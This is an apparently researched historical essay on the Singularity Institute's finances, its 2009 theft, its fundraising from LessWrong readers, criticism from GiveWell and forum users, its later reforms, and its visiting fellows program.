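The 2009 return reported a theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of the year's gross receipts and almost as much as ordinary donors later gave in the whole Tallinn-Evans drive. Calculating back from the 2010 return gives net assets of roughly $170,000 at the start of 2010. Without the theft, the institute would have had about $290,000. An early report of an arrest put the loss at $51,000, so the institute probably discovered the rest later.

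Readers wanted to know what had happened and whether it could happen again. One asked for the civil complaint and, when told the case was criminal, asked for the police report instead. Another commenter, who evidently knew something about the institute's affairs, said it had pressed criminal charges instead of suing so that people inside the organisation would expect it to prosecute. Board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed transactions at their monthly meetings. The board now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three large recent donors, so large donors held most of the seats and had a formal say in how the institute spent everyone's donations.

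One critic found it embarrassing that an organisation devoted to protecting humanity had fallen victim to such a common crime. The critic added that anyone who really believed the institute was reducing existential risk should think the theft had appreciably increased that risk. By that logic, the theft gave believers more reason to donate, unless the institute's poor controls made another theft likely.

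### The public support test

Depending on a few rich people also caused a legal difficulty, because large gifts count only partly towards the public support that US tax rules require. A passage from the institute in the thread for the summer 2011 drive explained that one person's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over several years. Public support has to make up at least 10% of the total, and preferably a third.

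If the charity's total support is *T* and donor *i* gives *g*ᵢ, the public share is

Σ min(*g*ᵢ, 0.02*T*) / *T*.

A charity with one donor therefore has a public share of 2%, however much that donor gives, and one with two donors has a share of at most 4%.

Suppose small donors give a total of *S* over the period, and one large donor gives *L*. The charity reaches a third if *S* + 0.02(*S* + *L*) is at least (*S* + *L*)/3, so *L* can be at most about 2.19 times *S*. If the small gifts total $300,000, the charity can accept up to about $657,400 from the large donor and still pass. If someone else then gives $1,000, that limit rises by roughly $2,190, to about $659,600.

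If five large donors each give more than 2% of the total, the same $1,000 allows nearly $3,290 from them. Five such donors also supply a public share of 10% by themselves, so the institute was probably in little danger of falling below the lower limit. When it told readers that it was "running short on public support", it presumably meant that its public share was short of a third.

This gave small donors leverage even without a matching drive, but only if a large donor wanted to give more than the rule allowed and the institute would have turned the extra money down. If Thiel had already given all he meant to give, another $1,000 from a reader would have added only $1,000.

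The warning may also have been out of date. The 2% limit comes from the version of the test for charities funded mainly by gifts, which fits the institute. But the passage described a four-year period, and charities had used a five-year period since their 2008 returns. The institute may have written the passage some years earlier. If so, the shortage could have dated from when Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell were giving most of the money.

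### Readers among the large donors

Some of the large donors were readers. The list of backers for the summer 2011 match has 19 entries and includes at least seven LessWrong users: Clippy, Rick Schwall, Mike Blume, Zvi Mowshowitz, John Salvatier, Guy Srinivasan and Louie Helm. Helm also worked for the institute. Zahra and Cartmell, who had made large gifts in 2007, were also on the list.

Forum users accounted for seven of the 19 entries (37%), but they may have given a smaller share of the $125,000. An equal split would have been about $6,600 per entry, and one backer who discussed the match on LessWrong had only $1,100 to give. The richer backers could easily have supplied most of the total.

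Jaan Tallinn is a more important case because he gave much more. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas. He did not find one, and became a donor. The staff were trying to convince Karnofsky, a sceptical evaluator, that impressive people endorsed them, so they had a reason to tell the story favourably.

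The story starts after Tallinn had already come across the ideas, which he might have found in Yudkowsky's essays, at the Summit or through a friend. If he found them in the essays, his money came from a reader in the broad sense, but he still seems to have been persuaded by his own enquiries rather than by an appeal in a thread. This isn't enough evidence to count him as a LessWrong recruit.

### Estimating the readers' share

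Form 990 does not include how donors heard about a charity, so the most direct evidence comes from LessWrong's 2012 survey, which asked users how much they gave each year to the institute or CFAR. The 961 people who answered reported an average of $309.30, or a total of about $297,000. That total is equal to 30% of the gifts the institute reported on its return for 2012. At least three-quarters of the respondents gave nothing, so at most about 240 people gave the whole amount.

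The total may depend heavily on one person. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied, was $3,921, more than 12 times the average. The largest gift must be at least the average of the squared gifts divided by the average gift, so at least one person reported giving about $50,000 or more. But the survey also asked about charitable giving in general, and the average and spread of those answers show that nobody reported more than about $36,000. The big donor may have skipped the general question or left the institute out of the answer. Alternatively, somebody may have typed an extra zero or been joking.

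The largest answer could have been as high as $122,000. Without it, the survey total would be between $175,000 and $247,000, or 17% to 25% of the institute's gifts. Some of this money went to CFAR, which would make the true share lower, but the survey also missed many people. About 1,390 accounts had written at least ten comments on LessWrong, while only about 600 of the people who took the survey had ever commented. Some of the missing users had left, but others were probably still reading and giving. A reasonable estimate for 2012 is that readers gave a sixth to a third of donations, or about 10% to 20% of the institute's total income.

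A separate estimate from the matching drives is similar. Ordinary donors gave $150,000 in the summer 2012 drive, or 15% of that year's gifts. The drive in *MIRI's 2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013) had a cap of $200,000, and the institute later reported completing it. If ordinary donors filled the cap, they again gave 15% of the total, this time for 2013. Not all of these donors read LessWrong, but readers also gave at other times of the year, so the errors partly cancel out.

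The available figures give only an upper limit on readers' share of donations in 2010. In the interview with Karnofsky, the staff said that Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year, out of a total of $500,000 to $700,000. Their estimate of the total was low, since the return for 2010 shows $756,002 in gifts. Tallinn and Evans put up another $125,000 for their drive. If all of this money arrived in 2010, the three men gave about half of that year's donations, and readers gave at most the other half. Readers probably gave much less, because the institute had other large donors.

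*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* suggests that the institute had by then found small donors well beyond the forum. Respondents gave more than $5.23 million to charity in 2013, with a median of $450 each, and the institute received more from them than any charity except GiveWell's three top picks. Effective altruists and LessWrong users overlapped, but these totals don't show how much of the institute's share came from people in both groups.

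Even a perfect count of readers' gifts would overstate what the forum itself raised. In the 2012 survey, 22% of respondents said they had been around since Overcoming Bias, and some of them may have supported the institute before LessWrong opened. Others could have learned of Yudkowsky's ideas at the Summit and started giving before they created an account.

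## Critics of the case for donating

Readers also used LessWrong to argue against giving to the institute. Their posts appeared alongside its appeals for donations, under the same voting rules, and its staff often replied in the comments. The best-known critics mostly agreed that existential risk deserved more attention, but doubted that donating to the institute would reduce it.

### Public relations

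In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics argued in a LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, that the institute was making a catastrophe more likely. Commenting on GiveWell's blog as Jonah S., he said he had written the post.

Jonah S. argued that when people find a speaker hard to believe, they think less of the speaker and then of any cause they connect with that speaker. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility "for seeing the planet through to safety". Jonah S. thought listeners would hear this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work mattered more than almost anyone else's. Because they couldn't check the claim, they would dismiss it, and some would dismiss existential risk too. Most of the clever people he had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Jonah S. therefore believed donations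 did harm on balance. He advised readers to withhold their money and tell the institute it could have it once its staff took more care over what they said in public.

This was a conditional pledge, like those in the matching drives, but the condition was the institute's own behaviour. It had the same weakness, because the institute had to believe the critics would pay.

There was little evidence of harm. Jonah S. knew some promising people whom Yudkowsky had put off, but he had not counted those Yudkowsky had attracted. Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, thought its overall effect on interest in existential risk was positive. Yudkowsky and other writers had convinced one newcomer to the forum that the risks deserved more attention, but the behaviour of people on the site made the newcomer wonder whether to be associated with it.

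Jonah S. also wrote to Vassar, and took his answer to mean that anyone who lost interest because of such remarks was too irrational to be much use. Jonah S. acknowledged that he might have misunderstood. If he was right, this was a poor policy for a charity that needed both donors and mathematicians, since people who misjudge a speaker's manner can still give money or do good mathematics.

A few days later, in *Transparency and Accountability* (2010), Jonah S. argued that the institute's lack of openness justified giving to VillageReach instead. A defender replied that he had ignored the Summit, the academic papers and a published list of the institute's achievements in 2009. Such a list shows that staff were working, but not that their work made anyone safer. Jonah S. later dropped the comparison with VillageReach and recommended a donor-advised fund, an account in which people set aside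 money for charity and choose the recipients later.

In February 2014 he partly retracted the criticism. He still thought his concerns about public relations had been legitimate, but said he had based them on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute and had given them too much weight. He added that they no longer applied to MIRI.

### Demands for evidence

Alexander Kruel, a German LessWrong user who wrote as XiXiDu, made a more basic complaint in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010). He could follow many of the arguments on the site but could not tell whether anything outside it supported them, and he pointed out that claims can be consistent with each other and still be fiction. He asked supporters what data they had based their probability estimates on, and why people gave considerable sums to an organisation whose reasoning no third party had reviewed. He also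 wondered why Kurzweil and Hanson were not giving the institute everything they had if the danger was so great.

The post drew more than 500 comments. Yudkowsky answered that Kruel had probably not read enough to judge. He recommended his debate with Hanson, a book on nanotechnology and his own essays on quantum mechanics, and asked other users to find the links because he was busy preparing for the Summit. He said that if Kruel was unsure, he should express his doubt as a probability, multiply it by what was at stake, and give to whichever charity did the most good per extra dollar. Yudkowsky did not think the lack of peer review meant much, since scientists gain no prestige from reading very long arguments by outsiders.

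He was right that donors cannot avoid acting on some estimate, because keeping the money is also a decision. But Kruel had asked where the estimate should come from, and reading more of Yudkowsky's work would not give him the independent check he wanted. There may have been an innocent reason why nobody had reviewed the arguments, but donors still had no reviews to rely on.

One donor gave Kruel a more practical answer. This person claimed to be only upper middle class, yet had paid more than 3% of the institute's operating costs for the year, which would be over $19,000 going by its 2010 return. The donor thought the institute would very likely fail, but had found nobody else who came close to working on the same problem. Calling the institute "what's left after a long process of elimination", the donor offered to switch if anyone could name something better. This is a good way to find the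 best charity in a small field, but it doesn't show that the charity is good enough to deserve the money.

### The outside view

People in the donation threads also argued about the "outside view", which means setting a claim's details aside and asking how often claims of that kind turn out to be true. Sceptics said that every group thinks its own cause is the best, so it was no surprise that readers of Yudkowsky's forum favoured Yudkowsky's charity. Supporters replied that this group had checked its conclusion with unusual care.

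If 100 groups each believe their own charity is the best in the world and one of them is right, an outsider who knows nothing else about a group should give it a 1% chance of being right. Suppose one group then checks its reasoning, and the check would change the minds of 80% of mistaken groups but never of the correct one. If the group still believes its charity is the best, its chance of being right rises to about 5%. The check would have to catch about 99% of mistakes to raise that chance to 50%.

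The sceptics could show that agreement among LessWrong users was very weak evidence for donating to the institute. That didn't show the institute was a bad choice, because the same argument would count against the best charity in the world. A donor also doesn't have to find the very best charity, as long as the one they choose is better than whatever else they would do with the money.

The supporters were right that being careful counts for something, but they needed some reason to think their checks would have caught a mistake. The consensus on the forum could not provide one, because people who checked the arguments and disagreed were likely to lose interest and leave. The remaining readers would mostly agree even if the checking was poor. Tallinn's search for a rebuttal was better evidence, though outsiders heard about it from the institute's staff.

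Another LessWrong commenter argued that any new AI theory was probably wrong, whoever proposed it, because so many had failed since the 1960s. The commenter accepted that the details could outweigh the field's poor record, but wanted to examine them before donating, and planned to give nothing until rich enough to ask for a few hours of Yudkowsky's time.

### GiveWell's assessment

GiveWell gave its first verdict on the institute in June 2010, before Kruel and Jonah S. wrote their posts. Karnofsky thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. But he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He planned to attend that year's Summit and said his view might shift in either direction.

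In the comments, Nick Beckstead defended giving to projects with a very small chance of success. With 7 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average. An effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that cut would still save seven lives on average. A voter in some American states has about the same chance of deciding a presidential election, and Beckstead did not think this made voting irrational.

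Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he could not confidently set any minimum on the institute's chance of success. Donating anyway would mean falling for "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger makes a threat so vast that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to justify handing over money. Beckstead's arithmetic is correct, but it can't establish whether a particular charity offers even a 1 in 10 million chance.

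When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they agreed with him on this point. They told him that they did not use the argument themselves, though other people might use it on their behalf. Some of their supporters did rely on it. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had argued mainly from the size of the stakes, and that for some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them.

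Karnofsky also asked in the interview whether more money would let the institute do much more. The staff said they had no immediate plans for it. They might improve their living and working space, and an eventual project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork for that. He took this to mean they were not yet asking him to recommend them to new donors. The institute had just finished one matching drive, and it started another about five months later. In January 2012 he wrote that its representatives now claimed to have room for more funding but had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

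Karnofsky was also concerned that he saw few achievements that would impress an outsider. The institute had little in the way of patents, publications or commercial products, and its papers were in philosophy. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals, but were wary of patents and products because useful knowledge about general AI might help somebody build a dangerous AI. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition and translation as harmless fields, but the staff disagreed.

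Tallinn and Karnofsky discussed a similar problem in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped for safety tools such as "tripwires", which would shut down an AI that behaved unexpectedly. He conceded that it was hard to value such tools when nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

Karnofsky (2012) set out his full case that May in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. Kruel, Jonah Sinick (presumably the Jonah S. of 2010) and John Salvatier, one of the matching donors from the summer of 2011, had read a draft. Karnofsky's technical objections were that even an AI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous, that the institute neglected safer software that only gives advice, and that its picture of the future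 was too specific to be likely.

The rest of the post was about the organisation, which he would have been wary of funding even if he had accepted its mission. He knew of no statement from Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing its specific views, and suspected from their speeches that both disagreed with it. He considered the strategic plan and monthly updates an improvement, but thought goals such as "publish more papers" were too vague to hold anyone to. He also thought the 2009 theft showed a major failure of hiring or financial control.

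Karnofsky especially doubted that the institute's staff and supporters were unusually rational, as they believed. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he did not think that enjoyable essays about rationality proved their author was good at it. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations as evidence. Without it, he feared that the institute would hire people who already agreed with it and blame poor reasoning when others rejected its arguments. His doubts also weakened the supporters' side of the outside view dispute, because they had offered their own carefulness as a reason to trust them.

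He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it, although he thought the case for some funding was stronger than the case for its current level. He said donors who cared about existential risk could use a donor-advised fund. He did not think they should support a charity just because it was the only organisation working on a problem.

### The institute's replies

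Muehlhauser had read the post before it appeared and agreed with much of it. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser listed improvements since September 2011, when he and Louie Helm had joined the staff. Yudkowsky added that these would have been impossible without more money than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, blaming "a gap in general rationality" instead. He said that many of the changes had cost very little, and that the donor database, expense tracking and basic bookkeeping were all covered in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that earlier donations had kept it going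 until it found someone who could.

That is a reasonable defence of the old donations, but it relies on hindsight, since nobody giving in 2009 could have known that Muehlhauser would join. When he arrived as an intern in April 2011, three months before the summer drive began, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, but by May 2012 he was happy to ask for money.

Some readers admired the candour, while others wondered what else the institute had missed if it had overlooked a beginner's guide. One thought a critic could take Muehlhauser's list to mean that "not being completely incompetent is worth bragging about". A commenter who had seen several small charities grow, including Wikimedia groups, thought the institute's slow start was quite normal. This makes the failures more forgivable, but it doesn't back up its supporters' claim to reason better than most people.

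Muehlhauser answered at length that July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He accepted that many of the institute's arguments were vague and said that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He said commercial products would distract staff from their main work. He thought people at the institute were more rational than most but had often overestimated themselves, and that rationality was only a weak predictor of success. If rationality predicts success only weakly, a lack of success is only weak evidence against their rationality, but outsiders also have few ways to confirm that they are rational.

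He explained more clearly why an institute that wanted to study Friendly AI spent so much time on other things. A research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until the institute had both, it had to build a movement through LessWrong, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The plan was coherent, but donors would have to wait for the research, and the plan set no date by which it should begin.

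Muehlhauser pointed out that the organisation holding the money in a donor-advised fund does not have to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that the large investment firms offering such accounts were unlikely to refuse a donor's request, and Muehlhauser came to agree. Muehlhauser made a stronger argument that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had donors, staff and experience with an odd and difficult cause.

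Karnofsky's critical post has 323 points on LessWrong, and Muehlhauser's long reply has 71. Votes are a poor measure of agreement, since people also reward good writing, but users were evidently willing to consider a carefully argued criticism.

### Reforms before and after May 2012

Many of the reforms were under way before Karnofsky's post.

| Change | When it began |
|---|---|
| Monthly board meetings | February 2010 |
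| Monthly financial reports | December 2010 |
| Separation of rationality training, later CFAR | By July 2011 |
| Published strategic plan | August 2011 |
| Progress reports, donor database and staff work logs | Between September 2011 and May 2012 |
| Consolidated bank accounts, with several people checking them | By May 2012 |
| More academic papers | By May 2012 |
| Detailed public replies to Karnofsky | July 2012 |
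| Sale of the Summit and turn to research | Announced in December 2012 |

Muehlhauser had started on the plan as an intern. He said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had spent more than a hundred hours on it with everyone in the organisation before the board approved it. Critics had been asking for more openness since 2010 and may have influenced him, but he had also seen the problems while working there.

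The institute introduced the financial controls in response to the theft. By July 2012, at least three staff members and an outside treasurer were checking the accounts regularly. The institute had won judgments ordering two former employees to repay everything they had taken, but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

In May 2012 Muehlhauser expected the institute to have more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all previous years combined, but this was less impressive than it sounded because the earlier total was very small. Outside researchers working under his direction also put in most of the hours on his own papers, so a higher count would not necessarily mean that the institute had many more researchers of its own.

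The institute turned to research after Karnofsky's post, and the change addressed one of the post's main complaints. It also fitted Muehlhauser's account, in which movement-building was always meant to come first. In July 2012 the institute had set a threshold of a few million dollars a year for making this change, but its income in 2013 was still below that. Either the threshold was too high, or handing the training to CFAR and selling the Summit had made research possible on a smaller budget.

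The institute's summer 2012 fundraising drive met its goal less than three months after Karnofsky advised people not to donate, and donations rose over the year as a whole. They might have risen further without his post, and some donors may have given because of the reforms he and Muehlhauser had discussed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose executive director was Karnofsky, recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite strong reservations about its research, partly to recognise its early work explaining the risks of AI.

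## The visiting fellows program

From the summer of 2009, the institute also invited LessWrong readers to live and work with its staff for between a week and several months, and paid for their food and lodging. These volunteers became known as visiting fellows. Living in the institute's house was a much bigger commitment than answering a donation appeal, and it let the staff see how people worked before offering them anything permanent.

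### The first call and the summer of 2009

Anna Salamon posted SIAI's call for volunteers and interns in April 2009, before there was a program. She said the institute was finding out who was interested and thinking about what they might do, but a summer project now looked likely. Volunteers would spend the summer in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some might be able to stay on afterwards.

Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in helping to reduce existential risk. Salamon also hoped they would have at least one strength from a long list, which included brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, a record of successfully completing large projects, the ability to get mundane things done reliably, and any unusual skill that the institute needed but had not realised it needed. She offered special consideration to promising young people, but said she was mostly looking for older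 people who had already succeeded at something.

She suggested that volunteers might improve forecasts about AI, write academic papers on its risks, or help design and test courses in rationality. One reader asked whether the institute was doing anything new. This reader had once tried volunteering for Yudkowsky, which ended badly for personal and outside reasons. The reader had not seriously considered volunteering again, mostly because the institute's short-term goals were unclear. The last useful thing the reader had seen from it was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's years-old proposal that a Friendly AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The reply was that there would be new projects if there was a summer group. The institute was therefore recruiting people partly to have projects, which helps explain why the list of useful skills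 was so broad.

Fifteen LessWrong readers spent time that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, south of San Francisco, according to Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). Those who later described themselves were less established than the people she had mostly hoped for. Henrik Jonsson, a Swedish software developer, had worked in the industry for less than a year, and Mike Blume was a doctoral student in physics.

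### The calls of December 2009 and May 2010

In her second call, on 1 December 2009, Salamon turned the summer project into a program people could join at any time of year. She posted a third call in May 2010, when very little time was left to apply for that summer.

| | April 2009 | December 2009 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | A likely summer project | Visits all year round | Summer visits, with later ones also open |
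| Length of stay | The summer, perhaps longer | No fixed length | A week to three months |
| Costs the institute paid | Not mentioned | Room and board, plus airfare if needed | Room, board and flights |

LessWrong was the main place to find the December call, Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), but Thomas McCabe copied it the same day to SL4, an older mailing list for people interested in the far future of technology. Some people who answered may have seen it there first, although many SL4 subscribers probably read LessWrong too.

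Salamon changed the basic requirements slightly between April and December. Applicants who previously had to be rational now had to "seriously aspire" to rationality, and they had to be passionate about reducing existential risk rather than just interested in it. She was asking for more commitment and a little less proof of ability, which makes sense for a program that had begun to present itself as a place to learn. She wrote that working with the summer group had transformed her world and that "it felt like I was learning to think".

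She also added to the list of useful traits, including management experience, extraversion, web design, a legal background and "cognitive diversity", which meant any difference from the typical LessWrong user that might help an applicant notice something the institute was missing. It was sensible to want such applicants, but advertising on LessWrong was an awkward way to find them.

Applicants could choose from a varied set of projects:

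- research on decision theory and on anthropic inference, which is reasoning that takes account of the fact that you have to exist in order to observe anything
- editing and publicising a forecasting website, *The Uncertain Future*
- improving LessWrong's wiki or writing good posts for the forum
- popular articles and videos to help particular groups understand the risks of AI
- academic papers on such questions as how quickly an AI might improve itself, and how many of the goals an AI could easily end up with would be foreign to human values.

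Salamon described the research on the foundations of AI as covering its "non-dangerous aspects", in keeping with the institute's worry that some knowledge about general AI could help the wrong people. Fellows recruited through LessWrong would also help run the site and write for it, through their work on the wiki and posts.

*Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (May 2010) gave as its first reason for applying that the institute was tackling "the world's most important task". A reader asked for some justified confidence that the institute could influence the future for the better and that its resources wouldn't do more good elsewhere. Another replied that nobody could guarantee success, and that everyone else in AI treated the danger as a distraction from the exciting work of building thinking machines. That reply gave a reason for somebody to work on the problem, but a person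 deciding how to spend a summer would also need to know whether a few weeks in the institute's house would make any difference to it.

The call also listed a tendency to win mathematics competitions as a good sign. One commenter, who had taught mathematics and scientific thinking to high-school students, wasn't sure the institute should want this. In the commenter's experience, students who were good at competitions but not much else often tackled only problems they were confident of solving, and adapted badly when a problem looked unfamiliar. The institute's own problems were very unfamiliar, but the call listed several traits and applicants did not need them all, so this one would have done harm only if the staff gave it too much weight.

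### Applying

People applied by email. In 2009 Salamon asked them to explain why they were interested and what skills they would bring, with evidence (a standard résumé was enough), and to suggest any projects they had in mind. By May 2010 she asked only for a résumé or something similar and a few sentences about why they were applying. She and the applicant then worked out the next step together, and she might ask for more material.

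Salamon did the first round of screening in April 2009 and was still reading the emails that December and the following May. Jasen Murray later ran the program. The surviving copy of the December call gives Murray's address for applications, but that may be a later edit.

Salamon urged hesitant readers to write to the institute. She had learned that several brilliant and capable people had never contacted it because they doubted their ability. She told readers that such timidity "destroys the world", since it keeps people from helping to save it, and asked them to let the institute decide whether to reject them. She reasoned that the institute could read an extra application in a moment but would lose a lot by missing a capable applicant.

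If an application takes ten minutes to read and a good fellow does 500 hours of useful work in three months, then reading it is worth the time as long as the applicant has at least a 1 in 3,000 chance of being a good fellow whom the institute would otherwise have missed. By that estimate, almost anyone interested should have applied. But the estimate leaves out the time it takes to answer applicants, which soon became the problem.

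Within about two days of the December post, 19 people had emailed. Some may not have been applying to visit, because Salamon had also invited email from anyone who cared about reducing risk but wanted to help later or in some other way. One of the 19 emails was caught by the spam filter of her institute account, and she found it only because the sender asked in the thread whether it had arrived. The sender had spent a fair bit of time writing it and overcoming the diffidence Salamon had described. Without asking, they might have taken the silence as a no.

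Another applicant, who had written on the Wednesday after the post, asked how long a reply would take. Salamon apologised for not yet having answered many of the emails and said a first reply would probably take one to three days. Others waited longer. One, who had written on 10 January, returned to the thread still without an answer to ask whether the message had arrived and whether the institute was now busy with other things. Slow replies are normal for a small charity, but they were a particular problem here because Salamon had just urged people who expected rejection to take the risk of writing.

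Some readers asked for advice in public instead. One was an 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school and was about to take an equivalency exam. He had just learned that people were working on existential risk as a real problem, and asked what skills to develop to be useful in a few years. Salamon told him to email her because, in her experience, people made much better decisions about how to reduce the risks when they talked with others first. She also answered in public for other readers, but warned him not to rely on general advice.

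She recommended learning to weigh evidence fairly even when emotions run high, and studying mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy. Programming was perhaps the most useful because it could also earn money. She also suggested learning to get on with people, keeping track of details, finishing things and exercising regularly. Unusually for a recruiting thread, she cautioned that acting on big conclusions about the future is an asset only for people who have reached them carefully, and can be dangerous for people who think as badly as most of the population does.

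A commenter thought it would be better to start such conversations on the forum and move to email only for personal matters, so that people too shy to write could read the answers and be encouraged by seeing others apply. The threads worked this way to some extent. In May 2010 readers gave one another a lot of karma for reporting that they had sent an email, just as they did for announcing donations. One of them defended the practice by citing Yudkowsky's essay on why people like them fail to cooperate. But announcing an application risked more embarrassment than announcing a gift, because the institute might well turn down an applicant, while it would accept $100 from anyone.

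### The old essay on AI programmers

The institute was itself to blame for some of the timidity. In about 2002, Yudkowsky had written an essay called *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer* (a seed AI is one that can improve itself). He explained over several pages that the programmers of a Friendly AI would have to be so good that the best on the planet might not be good enough. In the December 2009 thread, several readers said that the essay had put them off. To one, it sounded like "only the cool kids can play with us". Another always thought of Reid Barton, who had won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but guessed that Yudkowsky had meant to set a lower bar.

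The essay also predicted that the team would probably write its AI in Java, a common programming language. One commenter joked about nightmares in which the best programmers on Earth failed because they had used Java. Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted a language that was fast, ran on many processors, had large companies testing it and was not C++. He had expected coding to start within a few years, which he now found laughable. By 2009 he no longer thought building an AI was mainly a coding problem.

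Yudkowsky told readers that the essay's standards applied to people who wanted to be on the "Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not to everyone who wanted to work for the institute. He agreed that the essay needed updating and said he hadn't looked at it in a long while. He added that someone writing to him personally should still mention something like the Mathematical Olympiad, because it would help get his attention. He thought Salamon and others close to Vassar could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

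His distinction was clear enough, but readers had not understood it from the essay. One said the essay left only two real roles, donor and programmer, plus a limited number of places for programmers who were not geniuses. This reader had felt discouraged, but people had since suggested that there might be some use for them, and they had applied that day. Another reader said that almost everyone they had discussed it with outside the institute had the same misconception.

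Nobody can tell how many capable people read the essay and gave up, because those it discouraged most had probably stopped following the institute years before Salamon's call. The readers who complained were still following closely enough to see it. Even Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, had assumed he was not special enough to apply as an unpaid visiting fellow. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he recalls that Louie Helm had to call him on Skype and talk him into it. Muehlhauser does not blame the essay for his doubts, so some readers evidently underestimated themselves for other reasons.

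### What a fellow cost

Fellows cost the institute little because it paid only for their room, board and travel. When a reader in the December thread asked whether this came to about $1,000 a month each, the reply was that living expenses were somewhat lower, but $1,000 was a good estimate once international flights were included. At that rate, the 15 people of summer 2009 would have cost $45,000 if all had stayed three months. The true figure was probably well below that, since Jonsson stayed only five weeks.

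Salamon's salary was $36,000 a year when Holden Karnofsky interviewed the staff for GiveWell in February 2011, the lowest of the four full-time salaries they reported to him. The institute could house three fellows for what it paid her. But choosing the fellows, finding work for them and discussing it with them took up the time of the few people who could otherwise have been doing research. Most of the fellows also gave up income they would have earned elsewhere, which never appeared in the accounts. The lack of a stipend must have favoured students, people with savings and people like Jonsson who could use their holidays.

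The reader who asked about costs was thinking of paying their own way, and another asked whether this would help a borderline applicant. Paying might help but would not guarantee a place, because space and staff attention were also limited. Expensive flights from somewhere like Australia were no reason not to apply. Anyone who was serious about reducing risks and could cover their own expenses could almost certainly stay in the guest room for one to seven days. These visitors could use the time to talk through their careers, and they did not have to agree with the institute as long as they cared about evidence.

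By February 2011 the program cost about $15,000 a month, according to Karnofsky's published notes of his interview. The notes are inconsistent about who received money. According to one sentence, all the fellows and Murray received room and board plus $1,500 a month. Two sentences later, only Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk and Murray are listed as receiving the $1,500, and the others as receiving just room and board. Murray and Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, both commented on the notes before GiveWell published them, but neither cleared this up.

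The $15,000 total fits either version, assuming that room, board and travel still cost $1,000 a month per person. If everyone also received $1,500, the total would support six people, including Murray. If only the three named men received the $1,500, they would cost $7,500 together, and the other $7,500 would support seven or eight unpaid fellows.

The second version is more likely. It names the people who received the money, it matches the terms of the December call, and Muehlhauser still described the position as unpaid when he recalled applying for it in 2011. De Blanc is described elsewhere in the notes as a research fellow, and he and Rayhawk were both preparing work for an academic conference on general AI, so they were closer to badly paid staff than to summer visitors. The first version may have used "fellows" to mean research fellows like them.

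The program had become one of the institute's larger expenses. At $15,000 a month, it would cost $180,000 a year. That is 36% of the roughly $500,000 in yearly expenses that the staff reported to Karnofsky, or 28% of the spending on the institute's 2010 tax return. Some of the money, though, went to the three men with stipends, whose work the institute might have wanted to pay for anyway.

### What fellows did

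In the December thread, Jonsson described his five-week stay. He worked on the Singularity Summit website and on *The Uncertain Future*, wrote papers with Carl Shulman and another volunteer, Nick Tarleton, and read many books and papers. He also played games, took trips to San Francisco and argued about strange forms of decision theory.

Visitors to *The Uncertain Future* assigned their own probabilities to future events, and the site calculated what those probabilities implied. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance that computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI by a certain date, and a 40% chance that researchers will know how to build it by then if the computers are. This person should believe there is a 20% chance of both. The calculation might be useful because people often hold opinions about the separate steps without combining them.

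The academic papers were meant to interest universities in questions about AI risk. Shulman, who worked on some of them with Jonsson, was a volunteer with no more formal a position than the fellows until the institute hired him as a researcher in 2011. Muehlhauser later listed some of Shulman's papers from his volunteer years, including *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* and *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. Shulman knew the subject well, and fellows who helped with this kind of work learned from him.

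Before he came, Jonsson worried most that he would not be nearly talented enough, and he was relieved to find that he could contribute. He credited his training in computer science and his willingness to keep working on a project. He thought motivation mattered most in an applicant. He wrote that applicants did not have to share the institute's views, because others there would discuss any disagreement as thoroughly as the applicant wanted. His only regret was that he had read the forum for so long before getting in touch. When he wrote this, he had been back in the house for about three weeks, mainly to look for a programming job in the Bay Area, and he seemed to have found one. He planned to donate some of his earnings and keep helping with projects.

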